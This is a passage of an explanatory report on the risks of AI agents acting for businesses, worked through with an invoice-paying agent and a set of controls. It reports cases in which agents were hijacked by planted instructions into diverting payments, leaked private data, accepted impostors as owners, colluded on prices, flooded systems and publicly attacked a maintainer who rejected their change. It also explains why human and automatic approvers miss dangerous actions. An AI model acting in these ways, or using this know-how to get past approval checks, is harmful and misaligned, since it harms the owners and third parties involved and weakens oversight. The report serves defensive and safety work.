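In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft simulated a market to study agents that buy and sell for different owners. Customers' agents searched for businesses such as restaurants, asked for offers and paid, while businesses' agents replied and made proposals. The experiments included up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result for customers when the search tool gave them the right businesses, but did much worse when they had to search for themselves.

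Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. Responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did. If the accounts agent bought paper this way, a supplier would gain more from a faster agent than from a lower price.

The researchers also had some businesses use fake credentials, false claims of popularity, and planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these. The planted instructions made GPT-4o and two smaller open models send all their payments to the dishonest business. These models are from 2025, so the exact results are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. But a habit of taking the first offer is harder to spot than a stolen payment, because the customer still gets a meal or a box of paper.

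The biases of shopping agents could also lead to a kind of collusion between a marketplace and its sellers. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which both learn, without any agreement, to exploit these biases at the customer's expense.

Newer models are better at noticing when another agent is lying. In a test by Anthropic, an agent chose between routes using reports from four others, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could find contradictions by comparing them. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Nobody had warned the agents that a source might be dishonest, though a company could easily do so.

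### Agents with email, chat and memory

In most of the experiments described so far, agents have one clearly defined job. In February 2026, Natalie Shapira and colleagues reported a less controlled trial in *Agents of Chaos*, which has the same title as the review by Truong-Le and colleagues. They gave agents built on OpenClaw their own email accounts, files and persistent memory, and put them on a chat server. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks using the agents and trying to make them misbehave.

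In several of the eleven cases, an agent lost track of whose interests it served. One agent refused a stranger's direct request for a private detail in its owner's email, but then forwarded the whole email with the detail in it. Another accepted a stranger as its owner after the stranger copied the owner's display name and opened a new private chat. An accounts agent that made the same mistake would let anyone calling themselves "Finance Manager" approve a payment.

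Two agents also got stuck in a loop, replying to each other for at least nine days and using about 60,000 tokens. That many tokens cost very little, but a similar loop could be expensive if each reply placed an order.

The study shows that these failures can happen in a realistic setting with both people and agents. It doesn't show how often they would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers were looking for failures and chose which cases to describe.

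### Feedback at speed and the 2010 flash crash

Simple rules can also produce an absurd result when each responds to the other. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were offering the same textbook on flies for more than a million dollars. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, slightly undercutting it. The other set its price at 1.270589 times the first. After each had responded once, the price had changed by a factor of

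0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268.

The price therefore rose by about 27% each cycle and reached $23.7 million before someone intervened. Each rule might have worked well against a seller with a fixed price.

Such feedback did more harm on 6 May 2010. According to a report by two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, a fund manager's program began selling 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and resold them, largely to one another. This increased the volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price fell sharply until a safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contract for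 five seconds. The price then began to recover.

People still dispute how much each participant contributed. US prosecutors later charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large false orders that day.

AI agents share a basic mechanism with trading programs, in which one program's output triggers another's action faster than people can follow. A language model usually takes seconds to choose an action, far longer than a trading program, but it can write a program that acts faster. Anthropic saw this when it asked agents to manage jobs for a system with limited capacity. The agents wrote programs that checked the queue 30 times a second and flooded it. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

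The comparison is weaker in other ways. Unlike a fixed rule, a language model can recognise that a textbook should not cost $23.7 million. But a stock exchange can stop every participant at once and cancel trades afterwards, whereas agents that negotiate by email have no central operator that could do this. Agents may also be more alike than traders if many companies use the same model. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their part of a project.

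### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that Matt Schlicht launched in January 2026. Agents could post and reply, while people were only supposed to watch. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw. Within days, posts about a new religion, a private language and hostility to humans attracted worldwide attention, and some commentators took them as evidence that the agents were developing their own goals.

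Much of this activity came from people. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each. The site had no reliable way to check that a post came from an agent. An exposed database also let outsiders take over accounts. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenClaw and Moltbook as its case study of security failures in real systems.

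In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li tried to separate the agents' own behaviour from human direction. OpenClaw runs agents on a fixed schedule, so an agent tends to post at regular intervals unless its owner keeps giving it instructions. Li applied this test to 22,020 agents and examined six viral episodes, none of which came from a clearly autonomous agent. Three came from accounts with the irregular timing typical of human direction, one from an account with a mixed pattern, and two from accounts that had posted too little to classify. Four accounts had produced about a third of all the comments.

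Regular timing does not prove that an agent acted on its own, because its owner could have written instructions in advance telling it to found a religion. The model had also learned from much human writing about religions and rebellious machines. Moltbook is therefore better evidence of how poorly an open network can identify its users than of the goals agents form on their own.

Another OpenClaw incident shows how hard it can be to draw this line. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes how a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected a change proposed by an agent called MJ Rathbun. To try to get the decision reversed, the agent published an article attacking the volunteer. The agent's anonymous operator later said that nobody had told it to write the article, but the operator had given it a personality description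 that encouraged strong opinions and told it not to back down.

### Identity, rules, speed limits, logs and liability

Agents from different companies need a way to verify each other's identity. The trial by Shapira and colleagues showed that a display name is not enough. A digital signature tied to a registered company would let the accounts agent confirm that an offer came from its supplier. Anthropic points out that agents currently have "no reputation to lose". Signatures would also make reputation possible, because a company that cheated could not simply return under a new name. But a signed offer can still be dishonest, and suppliers that identify themselves correctly can still collude.

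A marketplace's rules can discourage some bad behaviour. For example, the marketplace could remove the reward for replying quickly by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them in random order. An agent that always took the first offer would still choose badly for its owner, but no seller could exploit this by replying faster.

Rules against collusion seem to need enforcement. *Institutional AI* compared three versions of a simulated market in which firms' agents decided how much to produce, with 90 runs of each. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules against it. Telling the agents not to collude made no reliable difference. When software checked for signs of collusion and applied published penalties, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. A real regulator would have less complete information than this software had.

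Limits on speed work well against runaway feedback. A five-second pause was enough in 2010, and a cap on requests would have protected Anthropic's job queue. Slower price changes could also make collusion less attractive. In the earlier example, if the second supplier could not respond to a price cut for two months, undercutting would pay £550 twice, and keeping prices high would be worthwhile from the fifth month instead of the third. But customers would also wait longer for legitimate price cuts. And a limit helps only if every agent has to go through a system that enforces it.

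Investigators may also need records from more than one owner. The accounts agent's log would show that it stayed at £2,100, but not why the supplier's agent refused. Qi and colleagues recommend logs that reveal any later tampering and contain as little personal information as possible. Companies have good reasons to keep their negotiating limits private, and sharing price records with competitors could make collusion easier, as the public list did in Anthropic's game. Giving the combined records to an independent investigator would be safer.

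Liability gives owners a reason to take these precautions. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot, rejecting the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That principle works when one company's system causes the harm, but Hammond and colleagues note that it is much less clear who should pay when no single agent caused it. The pricing experiments raise another problem, because US competition law generally treats price coordination as illegal only if the companies have some form of agreement, and two agents that separately learn to avoid a price war may never make an agreement.

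### Do laboratory tests exaggerate the danger?

Researchers often create the conditions that produce the failure. They tell agents to maximise profit, give them conflicting tasks, and leave out the customers, colleagues and laws that would restrain a real business. Many experiments also use several copies of one model. Anthropic expects real agents to behave less alike, since they will have different histories and will not all be Claude. Lynch and colleagues say they deliberately searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and they warn against using their failure rates to rank models.

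This is a strong reason not to use the percentages as forecasts. The failures themselves are harder to dismiss, because some have already happened outside experiments designed to produce them. The Mythos 5 agents shared a directory although nobody intended them to, and OpenAI's agents set up a message board without being asked. Laboratory tests can also understate the danger, since most involve no more than a few dozen agents and no criminals trying to profit.

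Developers and outside researchers disagree about how seriously to take failures that affect many agents at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives a low estimate of the expected harm from unknown, severe misbehaviour that appears only in certain situations. Anderson finds this broadly reasonable for present models, but thinks it underestimates the chance that one trigger in a shared environment could affect many agents at once.

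Field evidence could narrow this disagreement. Regulators could compare prices before and after competing sellers adopt agents, as Assad and colleagues did for petrol, and companies could report how often their agents clash with other people's. Developers could also test more for these problems before release. According to Anderson, as of August 2026 the only multi-agent evaluations in system cards were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5.

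## What should be in place before an agent is allowed to act?

Suppose the vendor of the accounts agent runs it for several hundred companies, and together these agents read one million emails, invoices and web pages from outsiders each month. If one item in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, the agents face 100 attacks a month. Let *N* be the number of items, *h* the hostile share and *s* the attack success rate per attempt. The expected number of hijacks is

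*N* × *h* × *s*.

In Gray Swan's July benchmark, single attack attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, the vendor should expect one hijack every five months with Claude Opus 5 and about three a month with GPT-5.6 Sol.

A single company has much less exposure. If its agent reads 2,000 items a month, the same assumptions give one hijack in about 200 years at the 0.2% rate and one in 13 years at the 3.1% rate. But fraudsters concentrate on people who pay invoices. If one item in 100 were hostile, the company could expect a hijack about every two years at the lower rate and every seven weeks at the higher.

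A company can count the items its agent reads and estimate what share are hostile from the fraud attempts its staff already catch. The success rate of attacks is harder to estimate, because a typical fraudster would probably succeed less often than the benchmark's proven attacks, while one who adapted to the agent might succeed more often.

Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. If the vendor's agents handle 10,000 requests a month and misread one in every 5,000 badly enough to cause harm, that adds two incidents a month to the total.

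### What one hijack can cost

The damage from a hijack depends on what the agent can reach and whether anyone can undo its actions. Suppose each company keeps £200,000 in the account that the agent pays from and notices a fraud within a day. The table shows the average combined loss to the vendor's customers from 100 attacks a month.

| What a hijacked agent can do | Loss per hijack | Monthly loss at 0.2% | Monthly loss at 3.1% |
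|---|---|---|---|
| Pay out the whole account | £200,000 | £40,000 | £620,000 |
| Pay out up to £5,000 a day | £5,000 | £1,000 | £15,500 |
| Pay out up to £5,000 a day, with a delay that lets the company cancel four-fifths of the money | £1,000 | £200 | £3,100 |

Using the more resistant model cuts the loss by a factor of about 15, while the daily limit cuts it by a factor of 40. Customers who use the less resistant model with both the limit and the delay lose far less than customers who use the more resistant model with neither. The limit is also more dependable, because the bank's software still enforces it if a new kind of attack suddenly raises the success rate.

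### Limiting what the agent can reach

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies use an invented procurement agent to show what can happen without least privilege. To avoid friction, an organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and inherits all of the agent's access. The attacker can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert, because these actions appear in the logs as the trusted agent's usual work.

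The accounts agent needs to read invoices and the supplier file and to make payments, but not to edit the supplier file, delete invoices or open the payroll. OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software risks, adds a principle of "least agency". Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* summarises this as granting only the autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires. An agent with only the access it needs could still have too much autonomy, for example if it could decide for itself to start a payment run at night.

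Each agent should also have its own credentials, since shared ones let an attacker move from one agent to the rest, as in the Zenity finding. The six agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job ends. They also recommend that software check permission at every request, because a check made only at start-up can become outdated. On Monday morning, the accounts agent could receive a key that works for two hours and only for that week's invoices.

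Test systems need to be separate from live ones, and an agent working in a test system should not have access to live credentials. The PocketOS agent did have such access. Separation can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic wrote in August that before its incidents it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation and to have the model try to break out under close supervision.

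The bank or the payment software should enforce a daily limit on total spending as well as a limit on each payment, and perhaps a lower limit for the first payment to a supplier's new account. With only a £5,000 limit per payment, a hijacked agent could empty the £200,000 account in 40 payments.

Staged commitment splits an action into steps and puts the irreversible one last. The accounts agent could prepare the day's payments by noon, and the manager would have until five o'clock to remove any of them before the bank sends the money. Instead of deleting an invoice immediately, the agent could move it to an archive, where software deletes it after 30 days.

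Backups protect records, but they cannot reverse a payment. They work only if the agent cannot delete them and someone has tried restoring them. A company should restore a copy of its supplier file before launch and time how long it takes.

### Which control fails against which cause

The next table applies these controls to the accounts agent. It also includes a phone call to the supplier to confirm any new bank details.

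| Control | Misunderstood goal | Injected instruction | False information | Interaction between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can pay only accounts in a supplier file that it cannot edit | Fails: a disputed invoice has a valid account | Blocks payment to a stranger's account | Fails if the file is wrong | Blocks payment to an account that neither agent checked |
| Daily spending limit | Caps payments, but not deletions | Caps the loss | Caps each payment, but the error can recur every month | Fails if each agent has its own limit |
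| Delay before money leaves | Helps if the manager reads the list | Helps if the payee looks unfamiliar | Fails: the payee looks normal | Fails if each checker relies on another |
| Phone call about new bank details | Fails: the details are correct | Exposes the fraud | Exposes a false number, if the change triggers a call | Helps if software demands a record of the call |
| Separate credentials for each agent | Fails: the agent misuses its own access | Confines the attacker to one agent's access | Fails | Limits the spread, but agents may still believe one another |
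| Tested backup | Restores deleted invoices | Restores records, but not money | Fails if the backup holds the same error | Restores records, but not a lost deal |

Misunderstood goals and false information get past the most controls, because both can lead to a payment that looks normal. Probes and CaMeL would strengthen the defences against injected instructions but do little about these two problems. The remedies for them are more ordinary, namely a written rule against paying disputed invoices and confirming every change to the supplier file with a second source.

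### How well people check an agent's requests

Having the manager approve each action may not cover every column, because human approval was the control that Microsoft's testers defeated most consistently. Microsoft gives three reasons for this. People who receive many requests stop reading them. Some systems let the model decide when to request approval, so an attacker can influence whether it does. An attacker can also divide a harmful action into small steps, none of which seems to need review. In several tests, an attack ran from start to finish without human involvement after someone had started the agent.

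Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of how much they read, since most requests are harmless and deserve approval.

Anthropic gathered stronger evidence in an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

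Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic approver, a classifier that reviews each tool call before it runs. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89.0%), including 800 that human testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so a manager responsible for the company's money might do better. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it was making the classifier the default setting. But the decline over a session fits Microsoft's account of fatigue, and Anthropic found that even its own specialist reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

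Frequent permission requests also lead people to switch the safeguard off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. As of June, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command.

### What an automatic approver misses

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether to approve an agent's actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and text planted in a web page never reaches it. The classifier performed worse when Anthropic included the explanations and results.

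In tests, an early version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Apollo Research later attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic responded with changes that cut the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%.

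In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" some work does not authorise an agent to overwrite the work's history. Similarly, if an accounts agent told to "clear the overdue invoices" tried to delete them, an automatic approver could approve the deletion because it might misread the request the same way the agent did.

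Anthropic says the classifier is an improvement for people who would otherwise skip the checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Asking about fewer and more important actions

People may check more carefully when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that gap must reflect disagreements about how to do the work rather than about safety, but it shows that people read the plans.

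Microsoft recommends stricter approval for actions that are harder to undo or could do more damage. Suppose the accounts agent makes 400 tool calls a week: 370 searches and other reads, 28 payments to known accounts and two proposed changes of bank details. If the manager spent 30 seconds on each, approval would take more than three hours a week. If the manager let the reads through without approval, spent three minutes a day checking a list of payments, and gave each change of bank details ten minutes, including a phone call, it would take 35 minutes.

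It is better to sort individual actions this way than whole industries or jobs. Syed and colleagues propose four tiers of risk and place the management of financial accounts in the second, for harm that is "significant but recoverable". But the same agent could pay an honest supplier's invoice twice, which is recoverable, and send money to a fraudster, which often is not.

Software, not the agent, should write the request for approval, based on the tool call. An agent that has obeyed a planted instruction might ask, "Complete routine update to supplier record?" A request built from the tool call would show that the stationery supplier's account number is about to change, with the old and new numbers. Microsoft also advises splitting combined actions, so that nobody can approve a harmless report and a change of bank details with one click.

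An accurate request doesn't protect against data that was already false. If someone has put a false account number in the supplier file, the software will display that number, and the manager will have no reason to question it.

The six agencies add that the people who design or run a system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Payment software can apply an approval rule every time, regardless of the model's output.

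### Testing the whole system

Testing the model alone would miss many of these failures. Microsoft says that testing complete systems on complete tasks is necessary to find attacks that bypass human approval or spread through agents' trust in one another.

For the accounts agent, the company could build a copy of its office with a false bank, mailbox and supplier file. It could then set up one test for each cause:

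- The manager asks the agent to "clear" the overdue invoices.
- An invoice contains hidden instructions to change a supplier's bank details.
- The supplier file already holds a wrong account number.
- The second agent replies "approved" after checking only the price.

The testers should then check the mock bank's records and the supplier file, because the agent's own report may leave out what went wrong. They should also repeat the tests after any change to the model, the tools or the instructions.

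Anthropic advises outside testers to confirm that the task is possible, because agents that cannot finish a task often look for routes outside its limits. It also advises them to state limits as instructions rather than as facts. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left the connection open, but the statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false, as it was in the July incidents.

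The agencies recommend varying the test conditions, for example by adding other agents or removing a tool. They acknowledge that small changes in wording can change the results of current tests, and that these tests reproduce only some of the conditions of real use. Clean results are therefore a reason to begin a limited trial rather than to give the agent access to the whole account.

### Logs and a way to stop the agent

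When a payment goes wrong, the company needs to know which agent made it, what that agent had read and who authorised the work. Ge recommends keeping a log that software can add to but not alter, recording every tool call with its inputs, result, time and the identity of the agent. The agencies advise against letting agents write to their own logs, and recommend that a person review any request to delete a log before it is carried out.

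Keeping such records adds little delay. Ge tested a system with four layers: isolation from the rest of the computer, a second model that checks each action, narrow permissions that expire, and a permanent log. The typical delay was about 980 milliseconds per call, and all but about 18 of those came from the second model. Reading the logs is harder. The agencies warn that logs can be very long and repetitive, and that when several agents share a job, each log may record only part of what happened.

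Someone must also be able to stop the agent without its cooperation. For the accounts agent, this should mean cancelling its credentials, halting its subagents and freezing any payments the bank has not yet sent. Closing the chat window would not stop a subagent that is still running or payments already waiting at the bank.

The company should practise stopping the agent and time how long it takes. An agent that can make 20 payments of £5,000 an hour, with no daily limit, could lose the company £25,000 in the 15 minutes it takes to find the person with the right password. Software can intervene faster than a person. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in one session, since repeated blocks may mean that the agent is trying to do something its user would not want.

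### Extending autonomy on evidence

The agencies recommend starting with low-risk tasks, adding access and independence in stages, and withdrawing them after failures. The accounts agent could begin by drafting payments for the manager to send. It could then pay known suppliers up to £500, and later up to £5,000.

The amount of evidence should grow with the possible loss. As with failed attacks, *n* independent payments without an error still allow a true error rate of up to about 3/*n*. If each error costs at most *L*, the expected loss per payment could therefore be as high as

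3*L*/*n*.

If an agent has made 600 payments without an error, its true error rate could still be about 0.5%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. With payments of up to £500, and assuming an error loses the full amount, the expected loss could be as high as £2.50 per payment. Raising the limit to £5,000 increases that figure to £25, and the agent would need a record of 6,000 correct payments to bring it back to £2.50. Most mid-sized companies would need years to make that many payments, which is a reason to add a delay or a second check instead of relying on the agent's record.

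An agent's good record with honest invoices is weak evidence of how it would respond to a skilled fraudster or a backdoor trigger. The record also becomes much less useful when the vendor replaces the model. Syed and colleagues describe a fuller process, with six phases from specification to monitoring and a risk decision at each, but nobody has yet tested whether it prevents failures.

### Official guidance

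Most of the official guidance written specifically for agents is voluntary. In December 2025 OWASP (2025) released a list of the ten most serious risks for agentic applications, which it said hundreds of experts had helped to shape. Giskard (2025) gives the ten titles:

1. Agent goal hijack
2. Tool misuse and exploitation
3. Identity and privilege abuse
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
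6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure inter-agent communication
8. Cascading failures
9. Human-agent trust exploitation
10. Rogue agents

The list covers injected instructions, false information and interaction between agents well. But none of its titles mentions an honest misunderstanding, so a company that used the list as a complete checklist might never test how its agent interprets an instruction such as "clear the overdue invoices".

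*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the agencies' guidance from May, says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer. In August, after the gym-booking incident, the Australian Signals Directorate repeated this advice for individuals. It recommended human approval particularly where an agent deals with other companies' services or other users.

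In the United States, much of the work takes place at NIST. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, asked for information on securing agents in January 2026. In October the center, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that use them. They include limiting access, stating the scope of each task, restricting network connections to an approved list, building ways to shut agents down, and holding drills. The guidance also recommends designing controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses.

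The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breach its operator's limits. An agent that deletes invoices on its own initiative could fit that definition, and the document lists unauthorised payments as an example. But the definition treats actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as instructed, so the £3,200 fraud would not count. A company may not know the cause for weeks, so it should start the same emergency response whether or not the definition applies.

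NIST is also working on how to identify agents. In its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks how existing standards might need to change. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the project would look at ways to trace each action to an agent and then to the person who authorized the agent. In late October, Booth published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second article in a NIST series on the subject. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft classification of attacks on agents and the remedies for them, is open for comment until 18 December.

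It is less clear how much the center will publish in future. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had no permanent leader, had staff reporting to the White House and had stopped publishing its research.

Voluntary guidance can still affect a company's legal position. In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring advises companies to expect growing compliance demands and to keep records of how they reduced the risks.

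### Who pays when an agent errs

After the £3,200 fraud, the company bears the loss first, because it still owes the real supplier. It could try to recover the money from the fraudster, the bank or the agent's vendor.

A company could not blame its agent for a mistaken order, because the agent has no money or legal standing. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument about a chatbot in the Air Canada case. In the United States, most states have adopted a 1999 model law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which recognises contracts formed by automated systems even if no person reviewed them. A company whose agent orders too much paper may therefore have to pay for it.

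Since October 2024, UK rules have required banks to reimburse many consumers, very small businesses and charities tricked into sending money to a fraudster, but the rules don't protect mid-sized companies.

A claim against the vendor would probably depend on the contract between them. The EU's 2024 product liability directive treats software as a product, but gives rights to individuals, not to a company that has lost money. Before launch, the accounts department should therefore check how the vendor's contract and the company's own insurance treat payments made by an agent.

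Companies in regulated industries have further duties. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, quotes Mick McNeil, who runs a company that sells controls for agents, as saying that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection". McNeil has a commercial interest in leaving responsibility with the banks, but less of one in admitting that his product has limits. The article also reports a warning from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority that companies building agents may need its authorisation.

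The company also has to make clear who is responsible for what. *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* makes the engineering and security teams responsible for technical causes, and the department that uses the agent responsible for wrong payments and similar events. Senior managers and the board decide how much risk to accept. Without such a division, the accounts department might assume that the security team was checking payments when it was only watching for intruders.

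### How narrow should a deployment be?

The six agencies argue for narrow deployment. Until security practices and testing methods mature, they say, organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly, and should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Results from adaptive attacks support this advice, since a defence that looks nearly perfect in one test can fail often in the next. Narrow deployment also makes sense because a company can widen an agent's access later, but cannot recall money that a fraudster has already withdrawn.

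Tight limits can remove most of the reason for having an agent. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes security chiefs struggling to restrain agents that have too much access. Anthropic reports that business customers who let its classifier approve actions complete about 25% more code changes than those who don't, but those customers chose the setting themselves and may have been more productive anyway. Tight limits can also reduce safety if people respond by turning the checks off.

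One user's habits suggest a compromise between automatic and manual approval. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer called Kai says he lets the classifier approve actions for all his own coding, often with three or four sessions running at once. When the agent reviews a colleague's work on his behalf, he goes back to checking each action himself.

Whether the accounts agent should have full access depends heavily on how many attacks it faces. Suppose that full access to the £200,000 account would save £300 more in staff time each month than access with a daily limit of £5,000. The agent reads 2,000 items a month, and attacks succeed 0.2% of the time. If one item in 10,000 is hostile, the expected loss is £80 a month with full access and £2 with the limit, so full access is better on average. If one item in 100 is hostile, the expected losses are £8,000 and £200, so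 full access is much worse, adding £7,800 in losses to save £300.

Even in the first case, the average does not show the small chance of losing £200,000 at once, which could close the business. The limit protects against such a loss and keeps most of the agent's usefulness, which lies in reading invoices, matching them to orders and preparing payments, all of which the company can check and undo. A coding or research agent is harder to confine in this way because it may need a new tool or website at any point, so its owner will have to rely more on isolation, backups and monitoring.
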